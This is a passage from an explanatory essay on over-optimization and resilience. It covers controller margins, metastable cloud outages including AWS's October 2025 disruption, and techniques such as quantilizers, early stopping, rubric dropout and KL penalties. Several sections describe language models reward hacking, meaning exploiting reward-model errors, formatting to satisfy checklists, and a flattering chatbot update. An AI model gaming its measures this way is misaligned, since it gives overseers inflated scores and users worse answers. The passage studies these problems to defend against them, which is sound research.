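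The conclusion also depends on the premise that errors in the model can do harm that far outweighs the benefit of the last few points of score. This is true when the discrepancy has a heavy tail, or when the measure overrates the most harmful designs. Whether it is true of a given algorithm is an empirical question. Engineers have long pushed designs to their theoretical best, and their experience provides some evidence that it often is.

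### An optimal controller with almost no margin

An automatic controller holds a plane on course or a furnace at its set temperature. It repeatedly measures the system, estimates its true state and applies a correction. The designer chooses a score that counts the errors and the effort spent on corrections. For a large class of simple systems, mathematicians know how to calculate the controller with the best average score, if the model of the system is exact.

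The model is never quite exact. A ship's rudder may turn the ship a little more sharply than the model assumes, so the controller overcorrects, measures an error on the other side and overcorrects again. The swings die out if the difference is small, but if it is too large, they grow until the ship is out of control. The safety margin is the largest difference the controller can tolerate.

When a controller can observe the system's state perfectly, the optimal design tolerates at least a twofold error in the strength of the response. In 1978, the American engineer John Doyle showed that no margin of error is guaranteed when the controller has to estimate the state from noisy measurements, as nearly all real controllers do.

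Doyle's proof is a single small example with two adjustable numbers. One, q, is how heavily errors count compared with effort, and the other, σ, is the strength of the random disturbances. Let f = 2 + √(4 + q) and d = 2 + √(4 + σ). The optimal controller loses control if the real response is stronger than the assumed one by more than 1/(df), or weaker by more than (d + f − 4)/(2df). With q and σ equal, that gives:

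| q and σ | Fails if the response is stronger by | Fails if the response is weaker by |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.6% | 12.5% |
| 60 | 1% | 8% |
| 9,996 | 0.01% | 1% |

The margin for error can be arbitrarily small. A designer who strongly prioritizes accuracy gets a controller that performs excellently in theory but is useless if the response is even 0.01% too strong.

The suggested remedy was to design the estimator as if the system contained more noise than it does. The controller is then no longer optimal for the stated problem, but it may tolerate more error in the model. This is a simple case of the argument for resilience, in which every step can be checked. It shows that a perfect score doesn't guarantee safety, so designers have to test the margin of each design separately, though it doesn't show that optimal controllers are usually this fragile.

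### Designs tuned to expected shocks

Doyle later worked with the physicist Jean Carlson on systems that designers or natural selection have tuned to survive in an uncertain environment. *Highly Optimized Tolerance* (2000) describes such systems as efficient and robust to the uncertainties they were designed for, but hypersensitive to design flaws and unanticipated disturbances. In *Complexity and robustness*, Carlson and Doyle argue that robustness and fragility occur together, so this "robust yet fragile" behaviour is not an accident of evolution or engineering.

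A forest with invented numbers shows why. It is a strip of 100 hectares, and firebreaks divide it into 12 sections. Each fire burns the one section in which it starts. A road runs past the western half, so 90% of fires start there. The forester can afford only 12 sections, and the smallest average loss comes from putting nine of them in the west and three in the east:

| Layout | Average loss, fires mostly in the west | Average loss, fires mostly in the east |
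|---|---|---|
| 9 sections west, 3 east | 6.7 hectares | 15.6 hectares |
| 6 sections west, 6 east | 8.3 hectares | 8.3 hectares |

The optimized layout saves 20% as long as the forecast holds. If a new campsite moves most of the fires to the east, the layout loses nearly twice as much as even spacing. Moving firebreaks to the west causes both the saving and the fragility, because each one moved leaves a larger section unprotected in the east.

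This work also offers another explanation for the heavy tails that worry El-Mhamdi and Hoang, who suspected feedback loops. In *Highly optimized tolerance*, Carlson and Doyle show that optimization itself can produce power laws, because a designer who balances yield against the resources needed for protection will leave rare cases exposed to very large losses. Their evidence comes from simple models of sand piles and of how things spread across a grid. The two results support each other only loosely, because Carlson and Doyle's power laws describe the sizes of disasters within one design, while El-Mhamdi and Hoang's theorems concern errors across many candidate designs.

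### What protection costs

In 2004 Dimitris Bertsimas and Melvyn Sim called the loss of performance the "price of robustness" and showed that it can be low. Their method protects a plan against a chosen number of its uncertain quantities taking their worst values together, rather than against all of them doing so. In one test, which packed 200 items under a weight limit, giving up about 1.5% of the value cut the risk of exceeding the limit to less than 1%.

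A smaller example shows where the trade-off comes from. A van can carry 1,000 kilograms. Each parcel is labelled 10 kilograms but weighs between 9 and 11, and is as likely to be over the labelled weight as under it.

| Parcels loaded | Capacity given up | Risk of overloading, if weights vary independently |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | None | About 50% |
| 97 | 3% | Under 1% |
| 95 | 5% | Under 1 in 500,000 |
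| 90 | 10% | None |

If the parcels' weights vary independently, heavy and light parcels mostly cancel out, and leaving three behind removes nearly all the risk. But if a faulty scale at the depot has let through a whole batch of 11-kilogram parcels, 97 of them weigh 1,067 kilograms. Even 95 would be too heavy, so only the expensive option of loading 90 is safe.

Feedback loops, like the faulty scale, keep errors from cancelling out. This happens when every driver follows the same app, or every trading program watches the same volume figure. Bertsimas and Sim's finding that robustness requires only a small loss of performance is therefore good news for a delivery firm, but it applies less to algorithms that affect their own surroundings.

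### A cloud service that cannot recover

Websites and apps run on the cloud, which consists of shared computers rented from other companies. When a request to one of these computers fails, the user's device usually tries again. Retrying is a sensible precaution, but it can keep a service down for hours after the original fault is gone.

Suppose a service can handle 1,000 requests a second and normally receives 800. Each failed request is retried up to three times. On an ordinary day, 1% of requests fail at random, and retrying cuts the share that never succeed from one in 100 to one in 100 million. Suppose also that an overloaded server answers no requests in time, because each one waits in the queue until the device that sent it has stopped waiting for a reply.

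Now a cable fault stops the service for a minute. All requests fail, so each is sent four times, and the load rises to 800 × 4 = 3,200 a second. The outage continues after engineers repair the cable, because this load is more than three times what the server can handle. Every request still fails and is sent four times, which keeps the load at 3,200. To end the outage, the operator would have to turn away more than two thirds of its users, bringing new requests below 250 a second, and then let them back gradually.

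The service was vulnerable the whole time, although nothing looked wrong. Its highest safe load, from which it would recover from any brief fault, depends on the retry policy:

| Retry policy | Load when everything fails | Highest safe load |
|---|---|---|
| No retries | 800 | 1,000 |
| Up to three, but retries capped at 10% of new requests | 880 | 909 |
| One retry | 1,600 | 500 |
| Up to three retries | 3,200 | 250 |

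An operator who wants full safety without changing the retry policy has to leave three quarters of the capacity idle. A cap on retries gives nearly the same protection with a loss of about 9%. On ordinary days the cap doesn't affect users, because only about 1% of requests need a retry and the limit is never reached.

Real servers usually answer some requests even when overloaded, but the pattern is common. Bronson, Aghayev and colleagues, who had years of experience with very large systems, named it in *Metastable failures in distributed systems* (2021). In a metastable failure, a temporary trigger pushes the system into a bad state and a feedback loop keeps it there. They note that the root cause is often a feature meant to improve efficiency or reliability. Brooker (2021), an engineer at Amazon Web Services, recommended the paper but thought it overstated its novelty, because people in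 control engineering, health care and operations research already knew such problems well.

Huang, Magnusson and colleagues (2022), in *Metastable Failures in the Wild*, searched public incident reports for more cases and found them at companies of many sizes. According to *Lecture 7 Dealing with Metastability*, university slides that summarize the study, retries were involved in more than half of the failures, and outages of 4 to 10 hours were common. Because companies chose which incidents to write up, the reports don't show what share of all outages follows this pattern.

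Farahbakhsh, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures*, trace the problem to parts that each work well alone. In their simulation, a server handles 35 requests per step, 30 new ones arrive, and users retry every four steps. The queue clears after a short surge in demand but grows without end after a longer one. Retrying makes sense for each user, and answering every message in turn makes sense for the server, but together they fill the server's time with requests it has already dealt with. Making users wait longer before each further retry fixes the failure, but Farahbakhsh and colleagues prefer to put retries in a separate queue and answer new requests first, which avoids the extra delay.

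### Amazon's outage of October 2025

Amazon Web Services (AWS), one of the largest cloud companies, has many services in its northern Virginia region that depend on a database called DynamoDB. According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025), requests to the database began to fail at 11:48 pm Pacific time on 19 October, and the errors ended at 2:40 am. The wider disruption continued until 2:20 pm, nearly 12 hours after the database recovered.

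The trigger was an ordinary bug. InfoQ (2025), a technology news site, reports that a hidden defect in an automated system left other programs unable to find the database's address. One of its effects looks much more like the retry example. While the database was down, the software that manages AWS's physical servers lost contact with many of them, and when the database returned, it tried to re-establish contact with all of them at once. The work took so long that attempts expired before finishing and went back into the queue, a state that AWS calls congestive collapse. At 4:14 am, engineers restricted incoming work and began restarting machines, which broke the loop.

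Other faults also prolonged the outage, and a cap on retries would not have prevented the original bug. The episode supports the narrower point that even a company with great expertise and every reason to avoid an outage did not foresee a loop in software it had written itself, with no voters or drivers involved.

*Analyzing Metastable Failures* (Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues, 2025) shows how an engineer can model such loops to predict when a service is vulnerable. It is also sometimes possible to protect a service without predicting the fault. Farahbakhsh and colleagues used an internal post-mortem to study an incident at a large gaming platform. The fault was hard to find without that hindsight, but they designed a replacement and proved that it would recover from any shock of a specified kind, using a method that doesn't require knowing the fault in advance. Similarly, the operator of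 the retry service only needs to know that 880 is less than 1,000, not whether a broken cable or a software bug will cause the next failure.

### Resilience as a better objective

A critic can reply that these methods are still optimization. The forester who spaces firebreaks evenly is minimizing the worst loss instead of the average one, and the operator who caps retries is maximizing service across both good and bad days. On this view, if a measure leaves something out, designers should add it to the measure.

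Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum (2025), in *Rethinking Optimization*, develop this view. They treat side effects as what economists call externalities, costs or benefits to people outside a decision, and add them to the quantity that the algorithm minimizes:

total cost = operator's cost + γ × harm to others − δ × benefit to others

The weights γ and δ can change as evidence of harm comes in. In one example, a company gives staff time slots at the water cooler to shorten the queue, which also ends useful conversations. An analyst who counted the lost conversations would have chosen differently.

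The critic is right that any sensible preference for resilience can, in principle, be written as a score, but the better score needs information that the designer may not have. In the forest, let p be the chance that most fires move to the east. The optimized layout loses 6.7 + 8.9p hectares on average, against 8.3 for even spacing, so even spacing is better if p is above about 19%. A forester who knows p should do this calculation. One who has no idea whether p is 5% or 50% can still space the firebreaks evenly and be sure that the average loss will be 8.3 hectares, wherever the fires start.

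Someone also has to choose the weights. Carissimo and Korecki point out that treating the choice of objective as another optimization problem leads to an infinite regress, since that problem needs an objective too. At some point a person has to make a value judgement. An optimizer that pushes hard on the improved formula will also exploit whatever that formula still omits. The objection is true by definition, but it doesn't weaken the practical advice to prefer protections that work without a precise estimate of the risk.

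### The cost of caution

Accepting a lower score means losing a real benefit, sometimes to people's health or time. In the invented sepsis example, early treatment prevented 20 cases of shock among 200 patients. A hospital that keeps the warning system off while it looks for feedback loops lets those cases happen. In the Bay Area simulation, rerouting saved the affected trips 16 minutes on average, and a city that banned it to protect quiet streets would take that time from drivers.

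Cloud engineers disagree about this. Huang and colleagues found that efficiency comes with vulnerability, since a smaller shock can collapse a busier system. Aleksey Charapko, who worked on both that study and Bronson's, defends running systems in the vulnerable state. In *It Is OK to Be Metastable*, Charapko recommends understanding the system and its workload, making triggers less likely to cause a collapse, and protecting the parts most at risk. An operator who insisted on staying below 250 requests a second would need capacity for 3,200 a second to serve 800 users, and few customers would pay for it.

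Defenders of resilience can answer that the efficiency lost depends greatly on the kind of protection. The retry cap reduces capacity by 9%, while idle servers reduce it by 75%, for about the same safety. In *Engineers and Economists Prize Efficiency, but Nature Favors Resilience*, Vardi (2021) gives his best-known example, blaming two crashes of the Boeing 737 Max on a flight-control program that relied on a single sensor. When the sensor failed, the program wrongly detected a stall and forced the plane into a dive. Each plane already carried a second sensor of the same type, so comparing the two would have been a very small burden next to the hundreds of lives lost.

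But a designer hardly needs the argument for resilience to accept a protection that barely lowers an algorithm's score. The objection is right that the argument gives no guidance on how much score to give up when a protection would lower it substantially and the harm it guards against is speculative. The argument is a reason to examine the trade-off, and anyone who uses it to reject an algorithm still has to show that the expected harm exceeds the benefit.

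### Competition

A company that pays for spare capacity may lose customers to one that doesn't. Suppose spare capacity costs 2% of revenue each year. Without it, a company has a 10% chance each year of an outage that costs 30% of revenue, an average loss of 3%, so spare capacity saves money on average. Yet the company without it does better in nine years out of ten, and has a 59% chance of doing better five years in a row. By then its managers may have been promoted, and the cautious company may have been sold.

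Vardi largely accepts this and concludes that resilience requires collective action and "cannot be left to markets". Vardi compares resilience to car insurance, which loses money for the average buyer and which many people would go without if the law allowed it. A rule that binds every competitor removes the disadvantage. Stock exchanges did this when they adopted common price limits after the flash crash.

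Vardi is less convincing on economics when citing the price of anarchy, the ratio behind the result on selfish drivers, to show that efficiency can fail society, but a high ratio indicates too little efficiency rather than too much.

Competition is a serious obstacle to resilience, but it doesn't show that resilience is a mistake. Cloud companies lose business when their services go down, so they have some reason to pay for protection voluntarily. Companies have much less incentive when the harm falls on outsiders, such as residents of a street that drivers use as a shortcut, and competition is then a strong reason to doubt that they will make their algorithms resilient voluntarily.

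### Over-optimizing resilience

If any measure can be over-optimized, so can a measure of resilience. Retries are an example. Measured by the share of requests that eventually succeed on ordinary days, a service with three retries is far more reliable than one with none. An engineer who tuned the service to that measure would add more retries, but each one would lower the maximum load from which the service can recover, and with unlimited retries no load would be safe.

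Alderson and Doyle (2010), in *Contrasting Views of Complexity and Their Implications For Network-Centric Infrastructures*, see this as a general pattern. They argue that advanced systems become complex mainly because people, or evolution, add mechanisms to make them robust, and that the added complexity makes them fragile in new ways. On this view, a designer can choose which shocks a system survives but can't make it survive all of them. Similarly, in the training experiment by Williams and colleagues, added safety data improved a chatbot's scores on standard safety tests but did little to stop it from encouraging drug use.

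One reply is to use limits instead of scores. Once retries are within a 10% cap, there is no reward for reducing them further, so the pressure that ruins a measure is mostly absent. But people can meet a limit without serving its purpose, and someone still has to choose the number. A 10% cap that protects a service at a load of 800 no longer does so at 950, because retries can raise the total to 1,045, more than the service can handle.

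A better reply relies on recovery, the other half of the definition of resilience. A designer who accepts that some failures will get through can keep the means to undo them. OpenAI restored the earlier version of GPT-4o in about a day because it still had that version. This kind of protection doesn't require predicting what will go wrong, and it is hard to exaggerate because the old version is either restored or not. But it works only to the extent that the algorithm's surroundings also return to their earlier state. When participants in the experiment on X switched off the algorithm, they kept following the accounts it had led them to.

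## Ways to limit over-optimization

Besides restoring an old version after damage has happened, designers can try to keep an algorithm from pushing its measure too far. They can stop optimizing early, choose partly at random, combine measures, stay close to a trusted starting point, or test how people respond. Using any of these techniques safely requires knowledge beyond the measure itself, and each fails when that knowledge is wrong.

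### Stopping early

El-Mhamdi and Hoang's rule of thumb is to keep at least a fraction ε of the candidates. This is a form of early stopping, but calculating ε requires knowing the goal.

In a laboratory, researchers can invent a goal that they can measure directly. The OpenAI paper *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* used a large reward model in place of human raters and treated its scores as the goal. The researchers trained smaller reward models to imitate the large one, then optimized a chatbot against the smaller models. The smaller models' scores kept rising, while the large model's score rose and then fell.

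When the chatbot writes n answers and submits the one with the highest measured score, the gain in the goal follows

gain = d(a − bd)

Here a and b are constants that depend on the small reward model, and d is the square root of the KL divergence, a measure of how far the probabilities of the chatbot's answers have moved from their starting values. For the best of n answers, the divergence is ln n − (n − 1)/n. The researchers fitted the formula to results for up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted results for up to 60,000.

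The formula implies that the gain changes slowly near its peak. Suppose the gain is greatest when choosing among 50 answers. Choosing among 10 or 400 still gives about 90% of the maximum gain, which disappears only at about 340,000. Maier and colleagues recommend a safety margin because nobody can locate the peak in advance, though they don't say how wide the margin should be. The formula supports their recommendation, since stopping well short of the peak gives up little of the gain.

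*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) describes this rise and fall as inevitable for a broad class of methods that select among finished answers, and offers an algorithm for tuning how strongly they favour high scores. But performance on the goal keeps rising if the errors in the scores follow a bell curve and are independent of quality.

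Outside the laboratory, a developer can watch a second score that plays no part in training and stop when it falls. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *EvalStop*, simulated a computing service on which 60% of the chatbot training runs eventually went bad and 40% stayed healthy:

| When to stop a run | Bad runs stopped | Healthy runs stopped |
|---|---|---|
| After two falls in a row in the outside score | 99.3% | 1.5% |
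| At a fixed point, 50% or 65% of the way through | 100% | 64.5% |
| When the training error levels off | 38.3% | 24.7% |

Stopping every run at a fixed point wastes most of the healthy ones, and the training error gives little warning because it levels off in both good and bad runs. The outside score did well partly because the simulation made it fall whenever quality fell, whereas a real outside score has errors. The score also has to be checked often, since checking it every 30% of a run instead of every 15% caught almost nothing in time.

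### Choosing at random among good options

Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed the quantilizer in a paper for a 2016 workshop. A quantilizer starts from a trusted set of plans, such as those a person might plausibly carry out, ranks them by score, and picks one at random from, say, the top 10% (MIRI, *New paper*, 2015).

Choosing at random from the top tenth of plans makes each of them ten times as likely as it would be in a random draw from the whole set, and rules out all the others. The average harm therefore can't be more than ten times that of a draw from the whole set, even if nobody knows which plans are harmful. *Embedded Agency* compares this to drawing from a large heap of apples with one rotten apple in it.

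Suppose the set has 1,000 plans, and the one with the highest score is a disaster that the measure fails to detect. If the scores follow a bell curve, the trade-off looks like this:

| Rule | Average score, in standard deviations above the set's average | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Any plan at random | 0 | 0.1% |
| Random plan from the top 10% | 1.8 | 1% |
| Random plan from the top 1% | 2.7 | 10% |
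| Highest-scoring plan | 3.2 | 100% |

Taylor proved that no other rule with the same limit on harm achieves a higher expected score. El-Mhamdi and Hoang's model describes the same procedure, since their result for the top fraction α is the average goal score of a candidate drawn at random from that fraction. In the employer's power-law case, choosing at random from the top quarter therefore gives a higher average goal score than choosing the candidate with the highest score.

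The guarantee depends on how safe the trusted set is. If 5% of its plans are disastrous, a tenfold increase in their probability allows a 50% chance of disaster. *when to use quantilization*, an online essay, argues that people who write a score may forget some failures but are unlikely to leave out mistakes they often make. That is reasonable for familiar tasks, but less so for a task no person has done.

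Repetition also weakens the protection. At a 1% risk per decision, the chance of at least one disaster in 100 decisions is 63%. If a disaster takes three unusual steps in a row, a quantilizer that chooses each step separately can make each step 10 times as likely, and the disaster 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000 times as likely. Taylor acknowledged that ordinary quantilizers do badly in repeated games.

Feedback causes a further problem, because the tenfold limit is based on the harm of each plan being fixed. A quiet street can absorb the few drivers who use it as a shortcut. If an app makes the shortcut ten times as popular and the harm per car grows in proportion to the number of cars, the total harm grows a hundredfold.

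The experimental evidence is modest. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) used a small grid with one to four squares worth 0.9 points each and one faulty square that displayed 1 point but was worth nothing. A standard learning program earned a high displayed reward but a low true reward. A quantilizing program earned about the same displayed reward and a much higher true reward, though its results varied more, and the best cut-off depended on the number of good squares.

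Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking*, tested a related method on simulated robot arms. One program proposed 75 movements at a time, and a second program predicted their results and scored them. The researchers put errors into the second program's predictions. They compared always choosing the top-scoring movement with choosing at random, weighted towards high scores. The table gives the share of attempts in which the robot finished its task safely. Without any selection, that share was 43.8%.

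| Error in the predictions | Top score | Weighted random choice |
|---|---|---|
| Arm responds too weakly | 48.7% | 53.0% |
| Arm responds too strongly | 47.8% | 52.2% |
| Objects in slightly wrong places | 44.5% | 45.8% |

Each percentage has a margin of error of about three points, so the gains are uncertain. They may also be overstated, because the random column shows a different weighting for each kind of error, and no single weighting worked best for all of them.

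### Combining measures

Suppose one design scores 5, 5 and 500 on three measures, and another scores 20 on all three. The first has the higher mean, 170 against 20, because of one extreme score. Its median is only 5, so a designer who ranks by the median picks the second.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang note that averaging n measures with independent errors of similar size divides the typical error by about √n, but leaves the tail of the error distribution as heavy as that of the worst measure. The median is less sensitive to extreme errors. If each of three measures has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a wild overestimate, the chance that at least one distorts the mean is about 3 in 1,000. The chance that two overestimate together and distort the median is about 3 in a million.

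Taking the median of three measures makes a heavy tail of errors thinner but doesn't remove it. If the errors are independent and each follows a power law with an exponent β of 3.5, the chance of an error above x falls as x^−2.5. The median's error is above x only when at least two of the three errors are, and the chance of that falls as x^−5, which corresponds to a β of 6. Over-optimization therefore starts later, but it still happens if selection is strong enough.

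All this assumes that the measures make independent errors, but measures built in similar ways tend to fail together. In the robot experiments, Khattar and colleagues tried discarding every movement that the second program predicted to be unsafe, but this filter relied on the same faulty predictions as the score. As the number of candidates rose from 5 to 75, the number of decisions in which an unsafe movement got through rose from 95 to 161.

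Reward models have the same weakness. Ensembles, which are groups of reward models that score answers jointly, helped to mitigate over-optimization in work by Coste and colleagues but did not eliminate it in work by Eisenstein and colleagues (both cited in Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026, *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*). An ensemble can cancel out mistakes that only one member makes, but not a bias toward long or flattering answers that all the members learned from the same raters.

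### Changing the measure at random

Computing many measures for every test takes a lot of resources. El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest choosing one at random each time, which may have an effect similar to averaging. Random choice therefore lacks the median's protection against extremes. If the readings are 5, 5 and 500, the expected value of a random choice is 170, while the median is 5.

In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained language models using a cheap judging program that scored each answer against a checklist of criteria, such as "well-organized". A model can learn to satisfy such criteria with tidy formatting, whatever the content. To discourage this, the researchers ignored a random 30% or 50% of the criteria at each training step. Every 20 steps, a stronger judge graded the model on new questions. The stronger judge cost 20 times as much, which was too expensive to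 use throughout training.

With the full checklist, the score the stronger judge gave on science questions peaked and then fell by 21.5 points by the end of training. Ignoring 30% of the criteria reduced the fall to 18.0 points, and ignoring 50% reduced it to 16.4, with peaks about as high as before. For the smallest model on medical questions, ignoring half the criteria made no difference.

Randomly dropping criteria has a limited effect partly because checklists contain near-duplicates. If three criteria require nearly the same thing and each has a 50% chance of being dropped, all three are dropped together only 12.5% of the time. Yang and colleagues got better results by dropping near-duplicates as a group, which removes the requirement half the time. The effect is also limited because the average incentive hardly changes. Random omission mainly adds noise to the reward for answers that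 depend on a single criterion, so a shortcut that satisfies most of the checklist is still rewarded.

### Staying close to the starting model

Developers who train a chatbot against a reward model often add a penalty for moving away from the model they started with. The computer then maximizes

average reward − λ × KL divergence

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. To calculate the divergence, the computer takes each possible answer's new probability, multiplies it by ln(new probability ÷ old probability), and adds up the results. The idea is that the starting model behaves acceptably, so a model that answers in much the same way should too.

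The penalty can fail if the reward model's errors have a heavy tail. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* summarizes a proof by Kwa and colleagues that, in this case, a model always exists with an arbitrarily high measured reward, a small penalty and low true quality.

Suppose, for example, that training leaves a chatbot unchanged except that, once in 1,000 times, it gives a worthless answer that the reward model scores far too highly. The penalty depends on how rare such an answer was before training. The probability that the starting model produced an answer with a score of s or more was 1/s² in the heavy-tailed case below and e^−s in the exponential case. The strength λ is 1.

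| Score of the worthless answer | Gain in average reward | Penalty, heavy tail | Penalty, exponential tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 0.006 | 1 |
| 1 million | 1,000 | 0.02 | 1,000 |
| 1 billion | 1 million | 0.03 | 1 million |

With the exponential tail, the penalty grows as fast as the gain, so any λ above about 1 removes the benefit of the trick. With the heavy tail, the penalty barely grows, and raising λ would only push the optimizer towards answers with even more absurd scores. The chatbot still gives its old answers 99.9% of the time, so users are hardly worse off than with the starting model, but the training hasn't helped them.

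In the second row, the probability of the worthless answer rises from one in a trillion to one in 1,000, a billionfold increase. The KL penalty allows this because it limits only an average over all answers. A quantilizer that draws from the top 10% of answers would prevent it, because it can raise the probability of any answer at most tenfold.

Kwa and colleagues found mostly thin tails in the reward models they examined, so the proof may describe an unusual case. Still, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* found that the penalty made performance on the goal level off sooner, much as stopping early would. For a given divergence, the penalty raised the measured reward without measurably improving performance on the goal, though this result may depend on the training settings. Training also used far more divergence than picking the best of n answers, so a limit that is safe for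 one method may not be safe for the other.

Aouad and colleagues asked how much divergence a developer should allow. In their model, true quality follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ, and people have compared M pairs of answers. If K is the permitted divergence and p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given question, the gain in quality can't exceed

σ√(2 × min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)})

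Once K exceeds ln(pM), more divergence can't raise this ceiling, and the model may drift towards the reward model's errors. The advice is to let K grow in step with ln(pM). Developers know M, unlike the correlation between measure and goal.

To test the formula, the researchers used a reward model with 70 billion parameters as the goal and varied the amount of data, M, from 600 to 300,000. The greatest gain closely followed √(ln M), although ln M fitted almost as well. Both grow very slowly. Over this 500-fold increase in data, √(ln M) rises by only 40%. The formula gives a ceiling but doesn't show where harm begins, and the experiment again used a program in place of people.

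### Testing with the feedback loop included

All these techniques can be tuned on stored data, but El-Mhamdi and Hoang consider tests on such data "very insufficient" because they leave out how the surroundings respond to the algorithm. The easiest way to include the response is to simulate it. But the simulation can also be wrong. In El-Mhamdi and Hoang's example, the designers underestimated the recommender's effect on the user's taste. A designer who doesn't know how easily users are influenced can run the simulation over a wide range of values and reject any algorithm that does badly at one of them.

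Staged release uses real people. The company gives the algorithm to a small share of users, checks the results and then expands. In the invented example of two roads and delayed traffic reports, the swings between the roads add 5p² minutes to the average trip, where p is the share of drivers who follow the app:

| Share following the app | Added time per trip |
|---|---|
| 10% | 3 seconds |
| 20% | 12 seconds |
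| 50% | 75 seconds |
| 100% | 5 minutes |

Someone who saw a 3-second delay at 10% use and assumed proportional growth would expect 30 seconds at full use, when the true figure is 300. They could notice the error at the second stage, because doubling the share quadruples the delay. But in practice, a few seconds would be hard to detect among ordinary variation in traffic.

It can be better to switch the algorithm for a whole city at once, as Google did in its traffic trial. This works when the response is quick and stays within the city. It works less well for feeds, because publishers take months to adapt and they write for readers everywhere.

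To measure slow effects on individuals, a company can keep a random group on the old version for months. Small effects require large groups. A simple comparison needs roughly 9,800 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.04 standard deviations, about the size of the effect on polarization in the largest re-ranking experiment. That is easy for a social media platform but not feasible for a hospital. People kept on the old version also miss any benefit of the new one. They are still exposed to its indirect effects, such as posts written to suit a new ranking, so the comparison misses that part of the harm.

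A trial's choice of outcome matters as much as its design. OpenAI's live trial of its flattering update mostly measured approval, so it missed the problem. A later outcome, such as whether users still valued the advice after a month, would have been more informative, but it would have delayed the release by a month. Such outcomes also stop being an independent check if a company tries hundreds of versions and keeps whichever scores best on them.

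### Assumptions, costs and evidence

Designers can use several of these techniques together, since they rest on different assumptions:

| Technique | Main assumption | Cost | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopping early | An outside score shows when the goal turns down | Some of the possible gain, plus regular evaluations | Laboratory curves with a program as the goal, and simulated stopping rules |
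| Random choice among good options | Harmful plans are rare in the trusted set, and using a plan more doesn't make it more harmful | The best plans | A proven limit on harm for single decisions, and small, uncertain gains in simulated robots |
| Median of several measures | Errors are mostly independent | Building and running every measure | Statistical theory, while ensembles of reward models reduce the problem without ending it |
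| Random choice of measure | No shortcut satisfies most of the measures | Noisier training | A slower decline in most training experiments |
| Penalty for leaving the starting model | Errors have thin tails | Less improvement as well as less harm | No measured advantage over stopping early, and a proof of failure with heavy tails |
| Testing with feedback | The test setting responds as the world would at full scale | Months of delay, and lost benefits for people left out | City-wide traffic trials and long experiments on social media, but no test of a feed's effect on what publishers write |
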